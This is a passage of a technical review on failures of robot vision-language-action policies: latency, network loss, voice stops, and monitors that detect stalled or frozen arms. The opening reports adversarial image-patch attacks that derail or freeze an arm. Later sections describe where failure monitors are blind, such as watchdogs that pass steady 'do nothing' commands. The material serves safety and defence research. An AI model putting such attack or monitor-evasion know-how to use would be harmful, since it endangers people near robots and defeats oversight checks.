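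The researchers saved the state of the simulation at several points after the patch began to affect the robot's movements. They resumed from each point with clean images and counted how often the robot still completed its task. For comparison, they did the same after using a patch with random content and after adding movement errors as large as those the attack caused.

| What had disturbed the arm | Success after 1 chunk (0.4 s) | Success after 5 chunks (2 s) |
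|---|---|---|
| Attack patch | 70.7% | 36.2% |
| Patch with random content | 93.3% | 95.7% |
| Equally large errors in random directions | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| Equally large errors in one constant direction | 96.0% | 87.0% |

Two seconds of attack made most episodes fail, and the size of the errors can't explain why. No object had left the workspace, and the failed runs ended because the robot ran out of steps. The attack had apparently moved the arm into positions from which the policy couldn't finish the task in time.

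Wu and colleagues also trained an addition to the network that corrects the robot's movements while the patch is still visible. On 26 episodes that the robot could still have saved, success rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when the correction began after one chunk, but only to 20.5% when it began after five. Other forms of training on attacked images worked about as well, and in every case the delay mattered more than the choice of method.

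These results don't carry over directly to a freeze. An arm that has stood still is where it was before, so the policy should be able to continue more easily once the image is clean, unless something in the scene has changed. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. The effect could still outlast the altered image. A model that also receives past frames, such as π0.7, might still receive altered frames for about five seconds after the attack ends. And if the robot's software treats the end token as a sign that the task is complete, the robot will wait for a new instruction even after the image is clean.

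## Delays between reasoning and movement

A robot with clean images and a well-trained policy can still stand motionless because its model hasn't finished computing. When nothing around the robot is moving, the pause merely delays the task, but if a plate is sliding past or someone has just called out, it also leaves the robot less time to respond usefully.

### Waiting for an answer or moving on an old one

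In synchronous operation, the robot finishes its movements, takes an image and holds its position until the model returns the next action chunk. In asynchronous operation, the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in simulation. The timeline uses the paper's settings, in which the robot makes 20 movements a second and executes five per chunk. In this example, the model takes 200 milliseconds to compute each chunk.

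| Time | Synchronous robot | Asynchronous robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Stops and takes an image; the model starts computing | Takes an image; the model starts computing while the robot makes the last four movements of the old chunk |
| 200 ms | Receives the chunk and starts movement 1 | Receives the chunk, skips movements 1–4, whose time has passed, and starts movement 5 |
| 250 ms | Starts movement 2 | Takes the next image, with movements 6–9 still to make |
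| 450 ms | Has made five movements; stops and takes an image | Receives the next chunk and continues without a pause |
| 650 ms | Starts moving again | Is still moving |

The synchronous robot stands still for 200 of every 450 milliseconds, or 44% of the time. The asynchronous robot never pauses, but its information is no fresher. In both cases, the average latency, from image to movement, is

average latency = (H − 1)/2 + L

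where H is the number of movements executed per chunk and L is the computing delay, both in steps of 50 milliseconds. With H = 5 and L = 4, the result is six steps, or 300 milliseconds. The latency exceeds the computing delay because the image continues to age while the robot works through the chunk.

An object moving at 0.1 m/s shifts 2 centimetres during the 200-millisecond delay. By the time of the average movement, it has shifted 3 centimetres, 1 of which would remain even if the model responded instantly.

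A robot can reduce the latency by starting a new computation as soon as the last one ends and switching to each new chunk on arrival. The average latency is then (3L − 1)/2 steps. If the model takes 50 milliseconds, the average is also 50 milliseconds, half the latency of a synchronous robot with an instant model. If it takes 200 milliseconds, the average is 275, hardly better than before. This continuous schedule also runs the model more often.

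Chunks also delay the response to new instructions. A robot that executes a whole 50-step chunk at 50 steps a second can't respond to a new instruction for up to one second, even if the model computes instantly. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a system with an explicit rule that ties each chunk to exactly one instruction.

A robot responds most slowly to a new instruction that arrives just after it has requested a chunk of actions, because the model computes that chunk from the old instruction and the robot then executes all of it. With a computing delay of 200 milliseconds, an asynchronous robot responds after 1.2 seconds in this case and a synchronous one after 1.4 seconds.

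### Separating the harm of old images from the harm of pauses

Wen and colleagues tested the robot on four tasks: dropping a package into a moving basket, setting a bowl on a moving plate, picking a bowl off a moving cabinet, and pulling open a drawer in a moving cabinet. The targets moved at 0.001 to 0.2 m/s, and the computing delay ranged from 0 to 250 milliseconds. The researchers ran 200 attempts for each combination. They extended the deadline by the length of the pauses so that the robot couldn't fail just because it ran out of time while waiting.

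When the targets were almost still, a delay of 200 milliseconds changed the success rate of the VLA π0.5 by only a few percentage points in synchronous operation. With targets moving at 0.1 m/s, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut its success rate at setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at picking up the bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

Part of the difference comes from the precision each task requires. The bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, so a shift of 2 centimetres uses two thirds of that tolerance. The basket's opening is 12.2 centimetres wide, so the same shift matters much less. But pauses can still make the robot miss the basket, because π0.5 moves its hand at nearly the same speed however fast the target is moving. With a 200-millisecond delay, stopping after every five movements reduced its average speed towards the basket by 34%.

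Old images and pauses normally occur together, but the asynchronous schedule in the timeline removes the pauses without changing the average latency. Any improvement must therefore come mostly from the continuous motion. With the basket moving at 0.1 m/s and a 200-millisecond delay, switching to this schedule raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5%.

Wen and colleagues then expressed both kinds of harm as an increase in the target's apparent speed:

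λ = 1 + a · (s − s₀)/s₀ + b · I/H

Here s is the average latency, s₀ is the average latency without a computing delay, and I is the number of steps the robot pauses per chunk. The constants a and b, which the researchers fitted to the results, measure the sensitivity to old images and to pauses. If λ is 1.5, the delay makes a target as difficult as one moving 1.5 times as fast would be without it. For synchronous operation with a 200-millisecond delay, (s − s₀)/s₀ is 2 and I/H is 0.8, which gives these values for π0.5:

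| Task | Increase in apparent speed from old images | Increase from pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Set bowl on moving plate | 66% | 26% |
| Pick bowl off moving cabinet | 46% | 6% |
| Drop package into moving basket | 8% | 47% |
| Open drawer of moving cabinet | −6% | 113% |

The small negative value has no physical meaning and probably reflects noise in the fit. The formula's predictions of π0.5's success rate had a typical error of 5.7 percentage points at delays not used in the fit.

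The balance between the two harms also depends on the policy. In a second simulator, the researchers tested DynamicVLA, a model trained on moving objects, and found that pauses were the main harm when it tried to grasp something. Pauses hardly affected grasping for π0.5.

The ranking of the models changed with speed as well. The basket results show π0.5 ahead when the target is almost still and MolmoAct2, another VLA, ahead when it moves:

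| Model | Basket almost still, no delay | Basket at 0.1 m/s, 200 ms, synchronous | Basket at 0.1 m/s, 200 ms, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.0% | 48.5% | 81.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 83.0% | 57.0% | 92.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 52.0% | 30.0% | 32.0% |

With the moving plate and a synchronous delay of 200 milliseconds, GR00T had the highest success rate of the three models at higher speeds, although it had the lowest when the plate was nearly still and there was no delay. All three succeeded about 97% of the time in the original static scenes, but GR00T's success rate fell far more than the others' when the plate started somewhere else. GR00T may therefore have done better at higher speeds because the moving plate passed through positions that suited it, and not necessarily because it handles delays better.

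Asynchronous operation can make a robot less successful when little is moving. With a delay of 250 milliseconds and a nearly still basket, π0.5 succeeded in 91.0% of synchronous attempts but only 76.0% of asynchronous ones. The asynchronous robot always skips the beginning of each chunk of planned movements and executes the later ones, which may be less accurate.

Results were similar in a small test of MolmoAct2 on a real low-cost arm, with five attempts per setting. The arm succeeded in every attempt when the objects were still. When a bag moved at 0.02 m/s, the arm picked it up and placed it in a bowl in three of five attempts with a latency setting of 267 milliseconds, and in none with 467 milliseconds. At 267 milliseconds, the arm dropped the bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 m/s in two of five attempts in synchronous operation, four with the schedule in the timeline and all five with the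 continuous schedule.

### When planning takes longer than moving

The delays in these tests are short compared with those of a large planner that writes its plan one value at a time. Xie and colleagues built such a system from π0.5 to study the problem. In their simulated tasks, each waypoint has eight values: six for the target posture, one for the gripper and one for the duration. A plan with seven waypoints therefore needs 7 × 8 = 56 runs of the language model, plus one to read the images and the instruction. These 57 runs must happen one after another. Plans for a two-armed robot, which has more joints, need up to 120 runs.

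On the real two-armed robot, a plan took an average of 1,094 milliseconds. With the executor's computing time and data transfer, the robot waited 1,266 milliseconds for about half a second of movement. The arms were waiting 71% of the time, close to what these figures imply:

1.27 / (1.27 + 0.5) ≈ 72%

Xie and colleagues changed the planner to produce a whole waypoint in each run, which reduced the maximum to eight runs on either robot. Planning time fell to 125 milliseconds and the total wait to 293 milliseconds. The arms moved 66% of the time, up from 29%. Even an instantaneous planner would only raise this to about 75%, because the executor and the data transfer would still take about 167 milliseconds per request.

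The real robot was no more successful with the faster planner, completing 46 of 60 attempts compared with 48 with the slower one. The tasks involved objects that stayed still, such as peppers and blocks, so waiting mainly made the tasks take longer.

The executor also barely used the plan it had waited for. The researchers replaced each planned target posture with the arm's current posture, in effect telling it to stay put. This changed the movements only 0.6% as much as drawing new random noise did. On LIBERO's long tasks, the robot succeeded in 91.0% of attempts with or without the real targets. The images and the instruction, which the executor also received, were enough to reach that success rate.

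A mistaken command from the planner to stay in place would therefore have done little to stop this robot, as long as the waypoint's duration was above zero. For the same reason, a correct target from the planner did little to make the arm move correctly.

Feeding the target into every layer of the executor made the movements depend heavily on the target, but at first success on the long tasks fell to 15%. In training, the distance to the target is almost exactly the sum of the movements to be learned, so the executor can reproduce them without using the images. Xie and colleagues prevented this by adding noise to the targets in training and sometimes hiding them completely. They also limited the new connection to the early, coarse stage of turning noise into movement.

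With these changes and the faster planner, success on the long tasks rose to 96.2%. Removing the targets now lowered it by 7.4 percentage points, so the executor was using them. The real robot completed 51 of 60 attempts, up from 46, but this improvement is too small to rule out chance. The researchers trained each version only once. They also added the waypoint planner themselves, so the original π0.5 may not have the same weakness.

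### Keeping a fast executor supplied

A slow planner doesn't have to stop the robot if the executor can continue without a new plan. Figure gives no update rate for the top layer of Helix 02, which interprets language. During a one-second delay in that layer, the middle layer could still send 200 sets of joint targets. Those targets would serve the old goal, so the robot would keep moving without responding to anything the top layer had yet to process. Helix 02 is no longer Figure's newest model. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure published results for Helix 2.5 in September 2026.

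In *CT-VAM*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an executor that needs language only when the task changes. It has 68 million parameters, about a fiftieth of π0's size, and runs on a small computer on the robot. It succeeded in 82.1% of LIBERO attempts, compared with 86.0% for π0. These tests used a task number instead of an instruction and had no planner, so the results don't show how well the executor would work with a planner.

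The executor computes its next chunk during the present one. If the computation finishes in time, the robot waits only for the very first chunk. But two chunks computed separately may not fit together, and the arm could jerk at the transition. Li and colleagues therefore make the new chunk begin with the movements that remain in the old one. As the network turns random noise into movements, they hold this overlapping part to

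A(τ) = (1 − τ) · noise + τ · Y

where Y is the remaining part of the old chunk and τ runs from 0 to 1, as in π0's procedure. At τ = 1 the overlap equals Y, so the transition is smooth. The price is that the robot follows its old plan during the overlap, even if the new image or instruction calls for something else.

### Losing the connection to a remote model

Many large models run on a server, so the robot also depends on a network. If the connection fails, the robot has only the movements it has already received. With 50-step chunks at 50 steps a second, these last at most one second. The robot then has to stop or switch to something simpler, even though the server may still have a correct plan that it cannot send to the motors.

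A slow connection can have a similar effect. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) reports results for simulated network delays with medians from 25 to 500 milliseconds in each direction. As the delay grew, the robots ran out of movements more often, whichever of three methods the server used to order their requests. Variation around the median had much less effect.

*Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) proposes choosing where a robot should be when it sends each request as it moves around a building. The robot may have moved into an area with a weak signal by the time the answer is ready, so the method considers the connection both where the robot sends the request and where it will receive the answer. The tests were simulations that used a map of measured signal strengths.

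Software can also handle short interruptions. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a framework that connects robots to models on other computers, stores the model's answers on the server. If a robot reconnects and repeats a request, it receives the stored answer, and the model doesn't run again. After a long interruption, though, the movements in that answer could be based on an outdated image, so the robot would need to check the image's age before executing them. The framework also has timeouts and heartbeat checks, which test whether the connection is alive.

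Running the model on the robot means it doesn't depend on the network, but it isn't always faster. Wen and colleagues estimated the delays of four installations and measured π0.5's success in simulation at setting a bowl on a plate moving at 0.075 m/s. Each installation used the schedule that suited it best.

| Where the model runs | Delay | Success |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot | 73 ms | 84.5% |
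| Nearby server for one robot, over Wi-Fi | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server, over 5G, five requests a second | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| Distant cloud server | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The nearby server did best because its graphics card was faster than the robot's own computer. These figures assume a connection that never fails.

A robot can also combine onboard and remote models. In *VLA Handover* (2026), a small VLA on the robot controls it most of the time and calls a larger one on a server only when the small one is likely to fail. On three of LIBERO's task sets, this recovered most of the larger model's advantage with a quarter to a half of the requests. It fell short on the long tasks, where the small model rarely succeeded alone. A robot with this design could keep moving without a network, but it would lose the larger model's help when it was likely to fail.

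### Interrupting a robot by voice

Running the model onboard doesn't shorten a chunk of actions that has already started. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two copies of the same model, one controlling the robot while the other listens. When someone says "stop", the listening copy produces a special halt token, and the software then interrupts the other copy and sends a stop command to the robot.

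On a real humanoid, this worked in all 30 trials, though with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. The robot also switched to a new task in 28 of 30 trials. In the two failures, the model treated the new instruction as conversation and gave only a spoken reply.

Liu and colleagues describe the stop as instantaneous but don't report how long it took. Spoken replies averaged 2.26 seconds in a separate test. The halt token comes before any speech, so stopping should be quicker, but the request still has to pass through a language model. Before the researchers trained it for this purpose, that model never responded correctly to an emergency stop.

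*End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) describes a single model that cancels an action when it hears an interruption. The model processes its input in one-second blocks, so it might not process a word spoken early in a block until the block ends.

Live voice services, which a robot maker might use for conversation, also miss interruptions. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in eight configurations for *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench*, a benchmark from the robot maker AgiBot. The services signalled that they had cancelled their response after 13.2% to 88.8% of user interruptions, depending on the configuration. The median time from a request to the first sound of a reply ranged from 1.03 to 4.20 seconds. These tests covered only the services' output, but Feng and colleagues plan to measure how quickly physical robots stop.

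A more direct path would recognise "stop" separately and delete the remaining movements without going through the language model. Voice assistants already do something similar. The one in *TASTE2* (2026) discards the speech it was about to play as soon as it detects a voice, before it recognises any words. In a robot that sends 50 commands a second, a stop signal could take effect at the next command, within 20 milliseconds. A hand moving at 0.25 m/s would travel half a centimetre in that time, plus its braking distance. If the robot had to finish a one-second chunk of movements first, the hand could travel 25 centimetres.

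A robot that stopped at any voice would halt whenever people talked nearby, so it would need to detect specific words, which takes longer and can miss some commands. Hardware stop functions don't rely on speech recognition.

Even an instruction that reaches the policy in time may not change what the robot does. *Causeway* (2026) reports tests that gave OpenVLA-OFT a different instruction partway through a task. From the starting position, the arm could reach the right object under all ten instructions. As it approached its first target, most instructions involving other objects stopped working, and in several tasks only one instruction still worked at the end. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) studies the same problem by comparing the change in the policy's movements to the change the new task requires.

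One solution is to undo part of the old task. *SwitchVLA* (2025) describes a policy that receives both the old and the new instruction and predicts whether to continue, reverse its recent movements or go straight to the new goal. Liu and colleagues' robot always retraces its movements to the starting position before it begins a new task. This may return it to a position from which it can follow the new instruction, but the person has to wait while the arm goes back.

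## Detecting that a robot has stopped when it should be moving

A robot arm that has stopped above a carrot may have frozen, but it may also be waiting for a person to step back, have finished its task, or be about to close its gripper. A single photograph of the arm or a single reading of its joints would look much the same in each case.

A monitor is a separate check that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. To recognise a freeze, it has to check the robot's lack of movement against other information, such as the messages between the robot's programs, the commands to the joints, the usual course of the task or the camera image.

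### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals while it is running. A watchdog timer counts down from a set value and restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches zero, it triggers a fixed response, such as stopping the motors. Suppose a robot receives 50 commands a second, one every 20 milliseconds, and treats each as a heartbeat. A watchdog set to 100 milliseconds triggers its response when five commands in a row fail to arrive.

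A watchdog timer catches a crashed program, a lost connection or a hung computer, but only on the link it monitors. In a layered robot such as Helix 02, the middle layer could keep sending joint targets after the language layer had crashed, and a watchdog at the motors would not trigger. Each link needs its own timer, and a planner that normally takes a second to answer needs a much longer limit than a motor controller.

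If a separate part of the program sends the heartbeat, it can continue while the model's computation hangs. Engineers can avoid this by using the model's output as the heartbeat. They can also label each command with the time its camera image was taken, so that the robot can reject commands based on old images.

A timer that restarts on every valid command also restarts when the command is to hold still. OpenVLA's "do nothing" token arrives on time, so a policy that has learned to pause, or one stopped by an altered image, can pass this check indefinitely.

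### Movement against command

The next check compares the joints' commanded movement with their actual movement. If the joints were commanded to move but didn't, the cause may be a jam, a dead motor or an obstacle.

Friction may also keep a robot from moving. Under a PD controller with a proportional gain (Kp) of 200 newton-metres per radian, a joint that needs 2 newton-metres to start turning won't move until its target is 0.01 radians (about 0.6°) away. If the policy's commands stay closer than that, the arm stays still even though none of them is zero. *STEP* (2026) describes this deadlock on real robots and detects it from the commands alone, by checking whether successive commands are nearly identical.

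A check that compares commanded movement with actual movement will pass when the policy commands no movement and the joints stay still. To catch this freeze, the monitor has to limit how long the robot may stay still while it has a task. The joint-movement threshold in Chen and colleagues' idling study sets such a limit.

*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) uses a similar rule. In its simulations, an agent pushes a block to a goal position, planning with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. The rule flags a stall if the agent has moved less than 2 pixels during a chunk and hasn't completed the task. The second condition keeps the rule from flagging an agent that has stopped because it finished. The simulator reports whether the task is complete, but a real robot would have to determine this another way.

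In 12 of the 15 settings tested, at least 96% of failures were stalls in which the block stayed in place. The agent usually stood still too, so the flag would have caught most of them. But when the planner drew random candidate plans, the agent always kept moving, and the block still stayed in place in 90–99% of failures in the three settings examined. A monitor that tracks only the robot's own position misses such stalls. The planner's forecasts did not reveal them either, because the model predicted progress that did not happen.

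*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested a movement check on two VLAs in LIBERO tasks with altered conditions. The monitor counts how many chunks have passed since the hand last moved more than a centimetre between one chunk and the next. It raised an alarm in 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failed runs and 52% of π0.5's, on average about 130 steps into a 220-step run. The failed runs included every kind of failure, and the hand had presumably kept moving in many of those the monitor missed. The monitor also interrupted about 7% of the runs that would have succeeded.

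### Progress against expectation

Measuring progress on the task would detect both a robot that has stopped completely and one that keeps moving without achieving anything, such as an arm that repeatedly misses a drawer handle. Tao and colleagues measured progress by checking whether any subgoal changed within 320 steps, but they got the state of the subgoals from a simulator, while a real robot has to estimate its progress.

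Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, take the estimate from the policy's own network. They ran π0.5 on 300 successful demonstrations of six simulated tasks and recorded its internal activity at every step. They labelled each step with the share of the run that remained:

remaining = 1 − t/T

where t is the current step and T the length of that run. They then fitted a probe, a simple linear formula that reads this share from the internal activity:

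reading = w · z + b

Here z is the list of roughly 2,000 numbers from one layer of the network, and w and b are constants chosen to fit the labels. The labels come from the clock, so nobody has to annotate the recordings or collect failures.

While the robot works, the monitor compares the reading with the value expected at that time, 1 − t/μ, where μ is the mean length of a successful run:

lag = reading − (1 − t/μ)

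If the expected task length μ is 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100, so the expected value is 0.5. A reading of 0.9 means that the network's activity resembles that of a robot with 90% of the task left. The lag is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which puts the robot 80 steps behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm when the lag exceeds a set threshold. A robot ahead of schedule has a negative lag, so it never triggers the alarm.

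The formula also gives the delay in detecting a freeze. If a robot that is on schedule freezes and its reading stays constant, the lag grows by 1/μ at each step. With a threshold of 0.3 and a μ of 200, the alarm comes 60 steps after the freeze, or three seconds at 20 steps a second. For a task ten times as long, the alarm takes 30 seconds at the same threshold. The lag would also grow while the robot waited for a person to move away, so the software would have to pause the step count during commanded halts.

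Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. They compared it with two versions of SAFE, an earlier monitor that also reads the policy's internal activity, and with Robometer, a vision-language model trained to estimate progress from video. The table shows the share of failures each method had detected by a given point in the run, with thresholds set to allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

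| Monitor | 25% of episode | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, retrained on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The probe missed 36% of failures and caught none in the first quarter of the episode, so it would be poor at detecting a robot that never starts. Its main advantage is that it needs less computation and data. Each reading takes 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 for Robometer, and it needs no examples of failure, whereas SAFE and the retrained Robometer also learned from 300 failed runs.

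The researchers tested how well the probe separated failed moments from normal ones in 20 runs of each of six tasks on a real robot arm. The score is the chance that the probe rates a failed moment higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. The paper gives an average of 0.78, but the mean of its six task scores is 0.72, and a rival method, FAIL-Detect, averages 0.76 when calculated the same way. The coffee result is odd because a probe trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on the coffee task.

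The probe could also miss a freeze that starts with a misperception. If an altered image makes the network register the task as finished, the reading might drop towards zero, and the robot would appear to be ahead of schedule. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't test this.

### Predicting failure from internal features

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to estimate how likely a run is to fail from the internal features of the VLA's last layer. Each training run is labelled only as a success or a failure, without marking when things went wrong. In the version without memory, the score is a running total, so it keeps rising while the robot stays in a state the network associates with failure.

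The paper reports that in most of OpenVLA's failed runs on long LIBERO tasks, the arm froze or trembled around one position. The features from these runs formed tight clusters, as expected when the network keeps receiving nearly the same input. In one example on a real arm, SAFE raised the alarm after the policy had frozen, so it detected that freeze but didn't predict it.

The monitor has to work on tasks it hasn't seen, because a VLA can receive any instruction. On unseen simulated tasks, the better version scored 0.78 for whole runs, on the same scale from guessing to perfect. On unseen tasks with a real arm, no method scored above 0.64. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulations, SAFE and the progress probe were about equal at recognising failed runs of unseen tasks (0.896 and 0.900), but SAFE was better at recognising the failed moments within them (0.866 against 0.794).

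Scores for whole runs can be misleading, because a simulated run usually ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one continues to the time limit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that simply counting the chunks so far separated failures from successes perfectly. Their movement monitor scored 0.979 on whole runs but only 0.637 on just the early part of each run. The LIBERO tests in *SAFE* avoid the problem by cutting all runs of a task to the same length. The progress probe's lag includes the elapsed time, so if the failed runs in its tests lasted longer, elapsed time alone may account for part of its score on whole runs.

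### Why steady predictions can hide a stall

Another source of evidence is whether a policy's successive predictions agree. If a policy predicts a chunk of h movements but executes only the first k, its next chunk includes new predictions for the remaining h − k. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a thesis that includes work first published in 2024, uses this overlap in a monitor called STAC.

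Comparing two single predictions would cause false alarms, since a policy may have two good ways around an obstacle and pick either at random. STAC therefore draws many predictions each time and measures how far the whole distribution has shifted. It adds up these shifts over the run:

score = D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + D(3, 4) + …

where D(1, 2) is the distance between what the first and second sets of predictions contain for the same moments. A policy that keeps changing its mind between left and right builds up a high score.

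A score that adds up the distances between a policy's successive predictions may stop growing when the policy freezes, because if every prediction is to stay still, those distances are close to zero. Chen and colleagues found that their policy's actions varied only about a sixth as much when it was idling as in other states, which is consistent with this.

A robot can stall even when its successive predictions almost agree. In *VREgo*, a robot holding a block executed only the first 8 steps of each 50-step predicted chunk, so it never reached step 48, where the gripper was due to open. Two successive chunks overlap in 42 steps and disagree about the gripper in only the last 3. A monitor that compares only hand positions would probably find almost nothing wrong.

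Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) use such a monitor in *VLA-FAIL*. It compares single predictions of the hand's position and smooths the result over time. They combine it with a check for internal features unlike those in the training data, and the two together add 1 to 3 milliseconds to each run of the model. The feature check tended to do better when a robot kept retrying an action in a loop. The method can miss a failure if both the features and the movements look normal, and they give the example of a robot "confidently stopping".

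### A vision-language model as a second opinion

Agia pairs STAC with a vision-language model for this reason. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and reasons in writing about whether the robot is making progress. The timing information helps distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one, since the two can look alike. Video is also important, because in one simulated task GPT-4o judged every run a failure when given only a single image.

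In simulated tests where the policy mostly failed in a steady way, STAC alone caught 44% of the failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but increased false alarms by 7%. In ten failed and ten successful runs of a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight failures, GPT-4o caught nine, and the two together caught all ten, with one false alarm.

GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia considers this acceptable because a lack of progress, unlike erratic movement, rarely needs urgent attention. That is true of a robot that is slow to tuck in a chair, but when standing still is itself dangerous, the delay reduces the time left to prevent harm, and 14 seconds is too long for many hazards.

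Newer monitors of this type are much faster. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 4 billion parameters that answers in 180 to 200 milliseconds on one graphics card. It uses the instruction and recent camera images to estimate the current phase of the task, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete. The completion estimate helps distinguish a frozen robot from one that has finished.

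In 40 trials with a real pair of arms that packed reels into a tote, Ajith and colleagues' system detected 15 of 18 failures and never triggered a recovery without cause. With so few trials, the true rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 7%. They don't specify what kinds of failure these were, so the result doesn't show how well the system detects freezes. An arm that stops before a grasp remains in the "pick" phase, so the system might also need a time limit for each phase.

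This speed and accuracy required training for the particular tasks. On recorded runs, RoboMonitor identified the phase correctly 93.6% of the time after training on 100 labelled episodes. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which received only a few examples in its prompt, was correct 74.7% of the time. Its rate of false phase changes was also higher, at 17.6% compared with 3.2% for RoboMonitor.

A fault in the robot's cameras also affects any monitor that relies on them. If the image freezes while the arm is moving, the monitor receives a picture of a motionless robot.

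| Check | Freezes it catches | Freezes it misses | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat or watchdog | Crashed program, lost connection, hung computation | Valid commands not to move | Brief network delays |
| Movement against command, with a limit on standing still | Jammed joint, commands too small to overcome friction, complete standstill | Arm that moves but achieves nothing | Commanded waits, pauses before precise movements |
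| Progress against expectation | Stalls with or without movement | Task wrongly registered as nearly complete, short freezes in long tasks | Slow or interrupted work |
| Agreement between successive predictions | Hesitation between conflicting plans | Steady predictions of no movement | Harmless changes of plan |
| Vision-language model | Visible lack of progress | Freezes shorter than its response time, anything the camera doesn't show | Slow robots |

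### Setting the threshold

Most of these monitors produce a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. A common method is conformal calibration. The developer records the highest score in each of a number of successful runs, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs, such as 5%, would have exceeded it. If later runs take place under the same conditions, the chance of a false alarm in a successful run is at most roughly that share.

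The number of recorded successful runs limits how low a false-alarm rate this method can guarantee. With M runs, setting the threshold at the highest score gives the lowest guaranteed rate, 1/(M + 1), so a 5% guarantee takes at least 19 runs. Agia's chair test had 10 runs for calibration, enough to guarantee a rate of about 9%.

The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned a SAFE-style monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate averaged 26.5% on new runs. For a robot that successfully completes 400 tasks a day, that would mean 106 false alarms instead of 20. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds runs with altered images and reworded instructions to training and calibration, and reports more reliable detection than SAFE under such changes.

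A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the real ones. Consider a monitor that raises an alarm when a robot with a task has stood still for W seconds. Suppose that the robot makes 1,000 legitimate pauses a day and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 seconds. The number of pauses that outlast the limit is

false alarms per day = 1,000 · e^(−W/2)

| Delay before the alarm (W) | False alarms per day |
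|---|---|
| 2 s | 368 |
| 5 s | 82 |
| 10 s | 7 |
| 15 s | 0.6 |

Each additional 4.6 seconds of waiting cuts false alarms by a factor of ten. Long pauses may be more common in practice than this distribution implies, in which case waiting longer would help less.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the robot responds to an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this for a robot that stops and restarts the task after every alarm. They counted one reset as equal to ten typical successful runs. In OpenVLA-OFT's failed runs, the movement monitor saved an average of 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to be reset and then repeat a task it would have completed. One false alarm therefore cancelled the benefit of detecting about 14 failures.

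With failures in 14% of runs, the monitor would have paid for itself only if its false-alarm rate had been below 1%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have needed a false-alarm rate of no more than about 3%. None of the monitors reliably did better than never intervening on the two VLAs in these tests. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT so that it failed more often, the SAFE-style monitor saved money in three of six tests.

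These calculations count only lost time. Where a freeze could injure someone, missing it costs far more than a reset.

A detector can also respond to doubtful cases with something milder than an alarm. *Reflex* (2026) describes a system that saves computing time by reusing stored movements and running the full policy only when needed. It estimates how far the robot has recently advanced and compares this with the slower successful runs. If the robot is behind even after a generous allowance for error, the system calls the full policy. If it is behind only when that allowance is left out, the robot executes fewer steps before the next check. The system may still miss a mild slowdown.

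## Getting a stalled robot moving again

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed a full reset after every alarm, but a stalled robot has options that take less work. It can try again from where it is, go back to an earlier position, switch to a different instruction or goal, or call a person. Each option depends on different facts about the situation.

| Response | When it can work | What the robot has to know |
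|---|---|---|
| Try again | The policy can produce a different movement from the same position | Whether its output varies and whether the joints obey |
| Go back | The policy can finish the task from an earlier position | Whether the way back is clear and what the gripper is holding |
| Change the instruction or goal | The policy has the skill but hasn't selected it | Which steps are complete and which comes next |
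| Call a person | The robot can't solve the problem, or moving is dangerous | Whether someone can come in time and whether the robot can safely wait |

Suppose a retry takes r seconds and works with probability p, while a person needs c seconds to solve the problem. Trying once before calling saves time on average if

r + (1 − p) · c < c, so p > r/c

If a retry takes 15 seconds and a person takes five minutes, trying a retry first saves time on average only if p, the chance that it works, exceeds 5%. For CoachSI's stalled policies, p would be too low with the original instruction (about 3%) but high enough when the instruction named the next step (about 13%). The calculation assumes that a failed retry does no damage.

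### Retracing the arm's path

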